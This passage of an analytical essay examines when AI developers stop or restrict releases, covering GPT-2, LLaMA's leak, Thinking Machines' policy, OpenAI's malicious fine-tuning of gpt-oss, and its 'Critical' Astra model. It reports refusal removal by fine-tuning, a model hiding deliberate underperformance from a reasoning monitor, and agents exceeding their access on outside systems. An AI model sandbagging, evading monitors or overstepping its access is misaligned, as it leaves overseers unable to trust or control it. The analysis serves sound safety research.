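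There is some evidence that other developers also showed restraint. The Grover team kept its largest versions private for a time, and the AI company Hugging Face chose not to release a large conversational model based on GPT-2. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its generator, explaining that it was as big as the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. AI21's restraint was weak, though, because a limit tied to what others have published rises whenever one of them publishes a larger model.

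The critics were right about the model. Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that anybody could by then train something similar for about $20. He linked to an essay in which Clark himself looked back on the decision and warned that even people who foresee a risk correctly are unlikely to get its timing right. The defenders have a decent case that practising while the stakes were low was worthwhile. But OpenAI practised delay, consultation and full release, and never the difficult part, which is explaining to waiting users why the next version isn't coming. The alarm also gave people who remember GPT-2 a reason to dismiss the next warning.

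### Stages by audience

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. In 2020 OpenAI offered it only through its own servers, and at first only to people it had approved. This let it widen access gradually. So OpenAI did stop publishing the weights of its leading language models, but no test result had triggered the decision, and hosted access also gave it a product to sell.

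The company's leaders still saw uses for openness. Willison (2026) quotes an email, disclosed in Elon Musk's lawsuit, that Sam Altman sent to OpenAI's board in October 2022. Altman wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. A developer that thinks about release this way will tend to base its decisions on what its rivals do, whatever threshold it has set.

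Limiting the audience works only as long as the weights don't leak. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted launch, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The same paper estimates that serious research into a system's effects on society takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

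The weights of Meta's LLaMA also became public. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of this family of language models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the files on the forum 4chan, where anyone could download them. Meta had given each approved researcher a complete copy, so a single leak was enough to release the weights to everyone. If each of 100 recipients independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the file, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Giving weights to a long list of trusted people is therefore close to publishing them. In July 2023 Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

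### Thinking Machines and its two questions

The most detailed recent version of the idea is the 31 July 2026 policy of Thinking Machines, whose founder, Mira Murati, worked at OpenAI during the GPT-2 episode. The policy makes release depend on whether the model is safe and whether the surrounding ecosystem is ready.

The company answers the first question by testing which harmful tasks a model can complete, how easy it is to obtain and use, and what happens when somebody removes its guardrails. The second question is how well everyone else can defend themselves. A model that finds software flaws is less dangerous once hospitals and banks have patched theirs and defenders have good tools for spotting attacks. So a model that is too risky to publish one year can be acceptable the next. OpenAI similarly hoped in 2019 that detectors would improve, but Thinking Machines makes outside defenses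 half of the decision.

But defenders need access to a capable model to prepare for it, and every expansion of access also lets in more people who might misuse it. The company therefore widens access in steps.

| Who gets access | What they can do | What the step is for |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders | Send requests to the hosted model | Finding and patching weaknesses early |
| Vetted defenders | Fine-tune the hosted model | Building tools that detect and block attacks |
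| Vetted safety researchers | Study the model's internal workings | Learning how safeguards fail and how dangerous the model could become |
| The public | Use the hosted model under monitoring | Seeing how people misuse it before the controls come off |
| Anyone | Download the weights | Full openness |

One step is hosted fine-tuning, in which customers retrain the model on their own data while the weights stay on the company's servers, so the company keeps the control that hosting gives it. Thinking Machines thinks this gives users most of the benefits of openness, and that it is less risky than publishing the weights but riskier than ordinary hosted access. The company also sells such a service, Tinker, so stopping at this step would cost it less than it would cost a developer with no hosted business. That makes a promise to stop somewhat easier to believe. The step for safety researchers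 could be more hazardous if it means sending them copies of the weights, because the company would then run the same risk that Meta did with LLaMA.

Thinking Machines says that at each step of a release it will choose "the most open option the evidence supports". On paper this improves on GPT-2's staged release, because the company has to make the case for opening up each time. It also states that the steps need not end with published weights, so a model could stay on the company's servers permanently.

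The company has not yet decided what would keep it there. It calls the policy a high-level framework and lists unanswered questions, including what evidence justifies moving on, how to treat uncertainty, how to measure the ecosystem's readiness and what should pause the sequence. It plans to publish "stop conditions" as it learns from its models. Until then, the condition that "the evidence supports it" is about as flexible as Zuckerberg's "qualitative change", and the company gathers much of the evidence and interprets it. The company deserves some credit for openly saying this part is missing, which OpenAI did not do in 2019.

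### How Inkling reached open weights

Thinking Machines had already published two models when it published the policy. It announced the larger one, Inkling, on 15 July and made its full weights available the same day (Thinking Machines, *Inkling*, 2026). The company was still testing a smaller version, and Willison (*Inkling*, 2026) noted the next day that it would release those weights once that work was complete. It released them on 30 July (Thinking Machines, *Introducing Inkling-Small*, 2026). Outside testers had early access to Inkling, but the public had no period of monitored access before its weights came out.

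Thinking Machines ran its own evaluations on weapons, hacking and general misuse, and tried harmful prompts in 17 languages. Four outside organisations tested the larger model, including FAR.AI, which tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned the models to see how dangerous others could make them, as OpenAI had done with its open-weight gpt-oss models. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

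This is a judgement about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools and models. The test was reasonable for Inkling, since the company had said openly that stronger models existed. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Inkling's training had used data generated by other open models, such as the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. But the test has the same weakness as OpenAI's credibility scores, because the baseline rises with every release. If ten models in a row each add 5 per cent to the danger, and each developer calls that immaterial, the danger after the tenth is 63 per cent higher than before the first.

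Marginal risk is also hard to measure. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits to work on problems that include estimating it, and describes the relation between an attacker's resources and the resulting risk as "poorly understood". Outsiders had little information to check the company's own estimate at launch, when Willison found the document describing Inkling much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies.

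Neither Inkling model put the company under much pressure to stop. That will change if the company trains a model clearly more dangerous than any already available to download, because it will no longer be able to justify release by pointing to what others have published.

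## Can a developer tell that a model has crossed the line before releasing it?

A developer that has promised to withhold dangerous models has to identify them before release. If its danger threshold is a capability, it has to estimate what the model could help somebody do. Developers have become fairly good at finding evidence of danger, but they are much worse at establishing that a model is safe to publish, partly because the people who download it can change it.

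### How developers test for dangerous capabilities

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes three main methods: automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials.

Most automated assessments are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can mark. One virology benchmark has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, written by specialists with PhDs. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, so developers can compare many models on the same questions. But benchmark scores can make a model look more dangerous than it is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that accuracy on written tasks may not predict success in a laboratory, and that a model may do well because similar questions appeared in its training data.

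Before a release, underestimating a model's abilities matters more than overestimating them. A model may score zero because it refuses to answer, and someone who downloads it can train the refusals away. An attacker can also keep trying long after a benchmark would have recorded a failure. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 per cent.

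In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers. They might check whether the model can plan an experiment or tell a good idea from a bad one, and they can follow up on promising answers, which a benchmark doesn't allow. The result depends heavily on who the specialists are and what resources they have. A small team working for a few weeks will also miss things that thousands of people who download the model could discover over several years.

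Uplift trials compare people who have the model with similar people who don't. They come closest to measuring how much a model helps a novice, which is what many thresholds describe. Zhang cites a March 2026 trial by the company Scale AI, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and two universities, in which novices with access to several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices who had only internet search. But a trial can't last as long as a determined attacker's project. A trial that gives novices the original model also misses the help they could get from a version that someone more skilled has modified.

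### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models called gpt-oss. Developers of earlier open-weight models had typically reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at OpenAI went further by retraining the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. The team called this malicious fine-tuning.

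They imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which the trainer rewards the model for giving the desired answers, and they had the advantage of OpenAI's own training software.

The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version further in biology and another in hacking. The biology version practised searching the web and learned from specialist data, including laboratory procedures that another model had inserted mistakes into. The hacking version practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, competition puzzles in which players break into a system to find hidden text. OpenAI did not publish either version.

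The team compared the results with those of o3, a hosted OpenAI model, and of three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The table combines the team's comparisons with the expert scores reported by the team and in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

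| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | 63% strong individual, 80% consensus | Between the two | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in published procedures) | 42% median, 54% consensus | Below both | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
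| Long answers on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Lower | About level with all three |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished procedures) | 36.4% strong individual | Below | Lower | Clearly above all three |

Testing only the released version of a model can be misleading. On the long-answer test, gpt-oss scored zero as released because it refused to answer, but it did better than the experts once its refusals were removed. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the improvement in biology to removing the refusals and adding the web browser, so an attacker could probably get much of that improvement for far less than a million dollars.

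SecureBio ran four more biology tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Fine-tuning barely improved the model's hacking. The fine-tuned model scored 3 points below o3 on professional-level challenges, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would risk detection on a live system.

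The model failed many of the hacking tests largely because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches, rather than because it lacked hacking skill. Better software around the model might correct some of these weaknesses without any change to the weights, and people who download the model will have years to write it. For this reason, OpenAI cautioned that its hacking scores "likely represent lower bounds".

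### How the results supported release

OpenAI used the study to test whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss to reach High in biology or hacking. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High even with OpenAI's own training methods. OpenAI also used the study to judge whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. It decided that the release would not, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results contributed to the decision to release the model.

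The conclusion about High relies a good deal on o3. If OpenAI had been wrong to place o3 below the threshold, doing slightly worse than o3 would not be very reassuring. METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release, described o3 as close to High. o3 had already beaten the expert scores on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, so a lot depended on the fourth, ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to find mistakes in laboratory procedures.

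The result also depended on which experts OpenAI chose for comparison. On the tacit knowledge test, every model beat a strong individual expert, but none beat the experts' consensus. From these results, a developer could truthfully report either that its model was above expert level or that it was below it.

METR therefore asked OpenAI for clear criteria for High, as one of 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine of the 17, and its tests improved as a result, but it did not publish the criteria. It told METR that it decides through "a holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not reveal the thresholds or explain how it had chosen them, so outsiders can't tell whether it has moved them.

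METR's review also had a narrow scope. OpenAI invited only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. The gpt-oss study was a serious attempt at measurement, but nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the model had met the condition for stopping its release.

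### The worst that downloaded weights allow

OpenAI still did more than its competitors. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026) knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with malicious fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines later did the same for Inkling.

Downloaders can also modify a model in ways other than fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues list several, such as merging it with another model or deleting parts of the network, and point out that a safeguard may survive one kind of attack and fail against another. Even a single method has too many possible settings to test every combination, and there is no standard procedure yet for deciding which ones to try. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats rigorous estimation of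 the worst case as an unsolved problem.

Developers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove, with little success. According to Casper and colleagues, the best methods that independent testers had examined withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Removing dangerous material from the training data has worked better in some studies. But in one of them, a model that had learned nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a relevant textbook or paper. A worst-case test therefore has to include the documents and tools that an attacker could supply.

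A developer that tests only the guarded versions of its models seems likely to underestimate the dangerous capabilities of the largest ones most. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the safeguards from models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and dangerous capabilities increased more in the larger models.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) draw a practical conclusion from this in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. They recommend judging a model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, and setting the danger threshold lower for open weights than for a hosted model. They reason that once a professional team has stripped a model's safeguards and published the result, people who could never have done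 it alone can download the modified version.

A developer also needs to define the attacker before testing. Among the 12 companies' safety policies that Zhang compared, the one from the start-up Magic had one of the clearest descriptions: a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others mentioned only "well-resourced" or "low-skilled" attackers. A developer that hasn't defined the attacker in advance can choose a weaker one after seeing the results.

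### The dangerous models that pass

Even a good test will clear some dangerous models. Suppose developers want to publish 1,000 models, 10 per cent of which are dangerous. The test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models and clears 90 per cent of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test raises the alarm | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Test clears the model | 20 | 810 | 830 |
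| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 830 models that pass, 20 are dangerous, or about 2.4 per cent. That is a big improvement on 10 per cent and may be good enough for a hosted model, which the developer can withdraw. But a developer that publishes the weights of ten cleared models has about a 22 per cent chance of permanently releasing at least one dangerous model, if the errors are independent.

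The 2.4 per cent figure also depends on the share of candidates that are dangerous. If that share rises from 10 to 30 per cent because models have become more capable, a test with the same accuracy clears 60 dangerous models and 630 safe ones, so nearly 9 per cent of the cleared models are dangerous. A developer's record of harmless releases is therefore weak evidence about its next model if that model is much more capable.

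False alarms create a different problem. In the original example, 90 of the 170 alarms concern safe models, so a developer that stops at every alarm will be wrong slightly more than half the time. Employees who want to ignore the next alarm can truthfully say that most have been false. But ignoring them all would mean publishing another 80 dangerous models.

A second test can help if it makes different mistakes. An equally accurate and fully independent test of the 830 cleared models would leave 4 dangerous models among 733, or about 0.5 per cent, but it would also hold back 81 more safe ones. Real tests are rarely that independent. Two benchmarks that both leave the model's refusals in place will tend to miss the same danger, so the second adds much less than it would in this example.

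### Who has to prove what

A stopping rule can require the developer to stop only when it has proof that a model is dangerous, or whenever it can't rule the danger out. A developer with a model in Karnofsky's grey zone could continue under the first rule but would have to stop under the second.

If the rule requires proof of danger to stop a release, whoever wants to stop has to supply that proof. The developer then benefits from its own ignorance, because a test it never runs can't prevent a release. If the developer instead has to rule the danger out, it has a strong reason to test thoroughly, since missing evidence counts against release. But it may have to withhold many safe models, possibly for a long time.

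Developers can rule out danger fairly easily while models are weak. Wallace and colleagues explained that a bad score on their hacking tests was strong evidence that a model lacked skills it would need to be High, though a good score would not prove that it was High. If a model can't complete a simple simulated attack, it is unlikely to manage a complicated real one. Once models start passing the simple tests, developers need harder ones, and eventually developers run out of those.

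Closed developers had reached this point by 2026. Zhang quotes Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the company warned that clearly ruling out its next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". OpenAI's evidence about Astra's hacking ability was also preliminary. That same February, the machine learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". He did not expect any amount of investment to change this in the foreseeable future.

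Krueger is right if "safe" means that nobody will ever find a way to do serious harm with the model, since no number of failed attempts could prove that. But regulators approve medicines without such proof, because they have decided in advance what evidence is good enough. A developer could do the same by promising to keep the weights private unless the maliciously fine-tuned model scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA, and an outside team with a fixed budget failed to push it higher. On the published results, gpt-oss would have met the first condition, but nobody tried the second.

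OpenAI accepted part of the burden of proof with gpt-oss. It looked hard for danger and argued from the results that the model was below the High threshold, instead of waiting for critics to show otherwise. But it didn't disclose how strong the evidence had to be, so it could have accepted weaker evidence without anyone noticing.

A developer should have to rule out the danger to an agreed standard before it releases open weights, because it can't recall them afterward. If it withholds a safe model by mistake, it can still release that model later.

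### When other people's models set the standard

Developers of open weights often ask the easier question of whether a release's marginal risk is small, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling. There is a good argument for this. If an equally dangerous model is already available for free, an attacker doesn't need the new one, and withholding the new one only deprives researchers and businesses of something useful.

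The baseline for gpt-oss rose while OpenAI was still testing it. At first OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. After other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the field. The new releases had made gpt-oss easier to justify, though gpt-oss itself had not changed. Within a year, gpt-oss was part of the justification for another model. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), published by the developers of an open-weight coding model, found that the model scored at or below the level of similar open models, including gpt-oss-120b, on chemical and biological tests.

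None of this required dishonesty. OpenAI's comparison probably even overstated how much danger gpt-oss added, because the team did not fine-tune the rival models and so underestimated how dangerous they could become.

A rising baseline can also allow releases to exceed a fixed danger threshold. Suppose the best downloadable model scores 20 on some scale of danger, and everyone agrees that a model above 50 would be too dangerous to publish. Each developer promises not to release a model that scores more than 5 points above the best one already available. If they all use their full allowance, the highest score after *n* releases is 20 + 5*n*. The sixth release reaches 50 and the seventh reaches 55, which is over the threshold, yet no developer has broken its promise. If seven different companies made the releases, each contributed equally to the increase.

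Wallace and colleagues anticipated this and recommended that developers of open-weight models consider absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues also warn that acceptable increases in risk can add up, and advise developers to review their thresholds periodically as capabilities rise.

The defence of marginal risk is sound when a release adds exactly nothing, because the best score then stays at 20. But in practice developers say that a release adds little. Wallace and colleagues thought gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability. Some of their results had margins of error several points wide, and a developer with tests like that can't reliably tell whether a release adds 5 points or none.

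Two models with equal scores aren't necessarily equally dangerous, either, because one that is cheaper to run can give many more people the same capability. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single high-end processor, and the smaller one can run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that ease of use might affect marginal risk, but they measured only test scores.

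A better rule would combine the two approaches. A developer could publish a model only if it added no more than 5 points and stayed at or below 50, whatever anyone else had released. The seventh developer would then have to stop, even though its model was only 5 points more dangerous than one anybody could already download and six other companies had published theirs.

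## What did closed developers do when a model reached their thresholds?

Closed developers, which keep their weights on their own servers and sell hosted access, have written the most detailed stopping rules in AI. Some have since had to apply those rules to models they wanted to sell. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that a new model had reached one of its thresholds, and in the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model reached the top level of that company's scale. Both companies had already published what they would do, so outsiders can compare that with what they did.

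### Twenty signatures and twelve policies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level had its own standards for preventing misuse and protecting the weights from theft. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2023) called a "living document", making clear from the start that the company intended to change it.

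In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They agreed to publish thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. METR counted only 12 published frameworks in December 2025, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had not published one. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but each developer still writes its own.

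The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example of how these policies work. It covers capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and describes a High and a Critical level for each in words. Automated tests with preset pass marks give a first indication of whether a model has reached a level.

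A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group then weighs the scores and other evidence and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. It also judges whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The process has a trigger, a measurement, a decider and an action. It lacks a consequence, since a breach leads only to "corrective action" that OpenAI itself chooses.

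### Does a threshold mean stop?

Reaching a threshold usually doesn't require a developer to stop. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR quotes, a capability threshold marks when "we need to upgrade our protections". The developer has to halt only if those protections aren't ready. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Six frameworks have both, and the one from the Canadian company Cohere has neither.

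OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and during the development of a Critical one. For Critical models, the framework's table of thresholds also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

The halt ends once the standard has been "specified". Writing a standard can take an afternoon, but building the controls and checking that they work can take months. After the halt, a milder rule applies, under which the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In its April 2025 summary of the new version, OpenAI described the Critical level as one that requires safeguards during development.

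OpenAI had not yet written the Critical standard at that point. It said it had no models at that level and expected to update the framework before it had one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the same month, argued that the document "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI needed to work that out sixteen months later.

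### Anthropic's precaution

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its ASL-3 safeguards switched on for the first time. The threshold for these safeguards was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied them as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had this ability, though it had not established that the model did. The safeguards included automated filters that block dangerous answers about such weapons, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights.

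This put the burden of proof on Anthropic. But the company released the model that day, and its policy required no pause because Anthropic judged the protections ready.

Eight days earlier, Anthropic had also relaxed its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with access to the systems that process the weights. The change may have been sensible, since such employees are very hard to stop. But Anthropic made it just before a launch that depended on the standard, when outsiders have most reason to be suspicious.

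The promise to pause was never tested in a similar way. METR still listed version 2.2 of the policy among those that set conditions for halting both deployment and development, but version 3.0 removed the pause commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic kept the obligation it could meet while still selling the model, and dropped the one that might have required it to give up a model. Its record therefore provides evidence that it will build safeguards on time, but none about whether it would have paused.

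### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI faced a possible threshold crossing on the night of 6 August 2026. Tests over the previous few days had shown large gains in the hacking ability of Astra, an unreleased model. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level.

A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated every earlier model, including Astra's predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

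OpenAI isolated its test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring the model wherever it acted through software. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls and let the rest continue. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, thought this might be the first time a leading lab had slowed development because of what its own AI could do.

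On 18 August OpenAI described a broader slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads also remained paused while engineers moved them to more secure systems. The new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that a warning about a serious security breach was false, they were expected to stop the activity.

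OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and declared the safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What its framework called for |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Said Astra might be Critical and paused work that fell short of new controls | Extra safeguards for a model forecast to reach Critical |
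| 18 August | Reported the training pause and said it would revise the framework | An update, which OpenAI expected to make before any model reached Critical |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise risk during development |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical | A halt until it had specified a Critical standard |
| 3 September | Released Astra with its strongest hacking functions restricted | Sufficient safeguards and approval by the leadership |

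### Where was the halt?

In early August, OpenAI had not formally decided that Astra was Critical, so it could have argued that the halt clause did not apply yet. It took precautions anyway and told the public within a day.

Work on Astra continued throughout August under tighter controls, which is consistent with the halt clause only if OpenAI had already specified a Critical standard. OpenAI did not identify one. *Path to Astra* comes closest, stating that the safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from exploiting unknown flaws in critical systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. These are reasonable aims, but an outsider could not use them to tell whether a particular set of safeguards passes.

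By the time OpenAI formally gave Astra the designation that was supposed to trigger a halt, most of the pause was over, and the company had restarted its large training run four days earlier.

News outlets disagreed about what OpenAI's framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that it committed the company to pausing development at the Critical threshold while it worked out further protections. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required the company to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. The text supports both readings, and OpenAI followed the one that let more work continue.

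OpenAI also did not update the framework in time. On 18 August, eleven days after the first warning, it still wrote that it "will evolve" the document. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that day that OpenAI was rewriting it. This did not technically break a promise, because OpenAI had said only that it expected to update the framework first. In 2018, it had similarly said that it expected to publish less of its research.

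### An honest designation

The evidence that Astra was Critical was strong but not conclusive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools, then supervised without offering ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser that lacked some of its normal protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official version. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

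Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have cited those failures and asked for more testing.

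Karnofsky raised the fear, about Anthropic's old policy, that pressure to release will lead a company to find its models harmless. OpenAI's decision to label its model Critical counts against this. But the pressure was weaker here, which made it easier to be honest about the test result. On OpenAI's reading of its own rule, the label meant losing some weeks and a good deal of computing power, but not giving up the model.

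### What the public got

OpenAI withheld Astra's most advanced hacking functions from ordinary users. It reserved them at first for a small group of testers, and planned to extend access to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. When OpenAI asked for working demonstrations that a flaw could be exploited, the ordinary version completed 2.4 per cent of the tasks and the defenders' version completed 92 per cent.

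OpenAI also accepted some inconvenience for its customers, warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of hacking requests designed to trick it, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. Four private companies that tried to break the safeguards found no method serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

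However, one of the safeguards had become less reliable. OpenAI relies on monitors that read a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, conceded that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one experiment, researchers told the models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's.

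Astra did this on instruction, and in other tests it broke security rules less often than Sol. But according to the system card, OpenAI probably could not reliably detect it if the model tried to underperform in secret. A model that can hide its abilities can test below a threshold it has actually reached, so the stopping rule would not be triggered. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, although the institute had little time and could not finish its tests of longer tasks.

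OpenAI's leadership decided, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. The leadership and the group both relied on an internal report. OpenAI published only a summary of it, with good reason, because attackers could use some of the details. But OpenAI also never published how strong the safeguards had to be, so nobody outside the company can say which result would have stopped it from releasing Astra.

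### Pauses without thresholds

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, both times after its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, exceeded their limits on Hugging Face's systems and on US government websites. *Path to Astra* says the two-week pause came after the Hugging Face incident, though OpenAI's post of 18 August gives early evidence about Astra as a second reason for slowing down. Fortune called that pause the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety concerns.

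The second pause came in late September, about three weeks after Astra's release. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again. OpenAI can declare that confidence whenever it likes. The pause applied only to training, and on 29 September OpenAI added a section to Astra's system card about Dots, always-on agents that run on Astra.

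These events suggest that the top threshold was in the wrong place. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face breach, as High, so the framework did not require Critical safeguards for it. On 18 August, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training and testing run in which models used tools, and that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework.

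Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI deactivated a second unreleased model, which had played a key role in the breach. This looks more like a real stop, but OpenAI had not named the model or said what it would have been worth, so it is hard to know how much the company gave up. OpenAI acted after harm had already happened, which is similar to the trigger in Zuckerberg's 2026 letter.

Since then the controls have become more specific. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that on 18 November OpenAI published separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Models are now trained without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. These controls make stopping much easier in practice, but they don't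 settle when OpenAI must stop.

OpenAI has also proposed thresholds for the whole industry. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a post in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company called for limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each limit before going further. The first check would measure how well people can monitor a model, the area in which Astra had got worse. OpenAI did not specify the threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

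The post suggests using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as one way to tell when a model has reached a limit. Perplexity would be easy to compare and hard to dispute, like key length in the cryptography export rules. It might also share key length's weakness, because a measure of general ability doesn't distinguish a dangerous model from a merely capable one.

### A threshold with numbers

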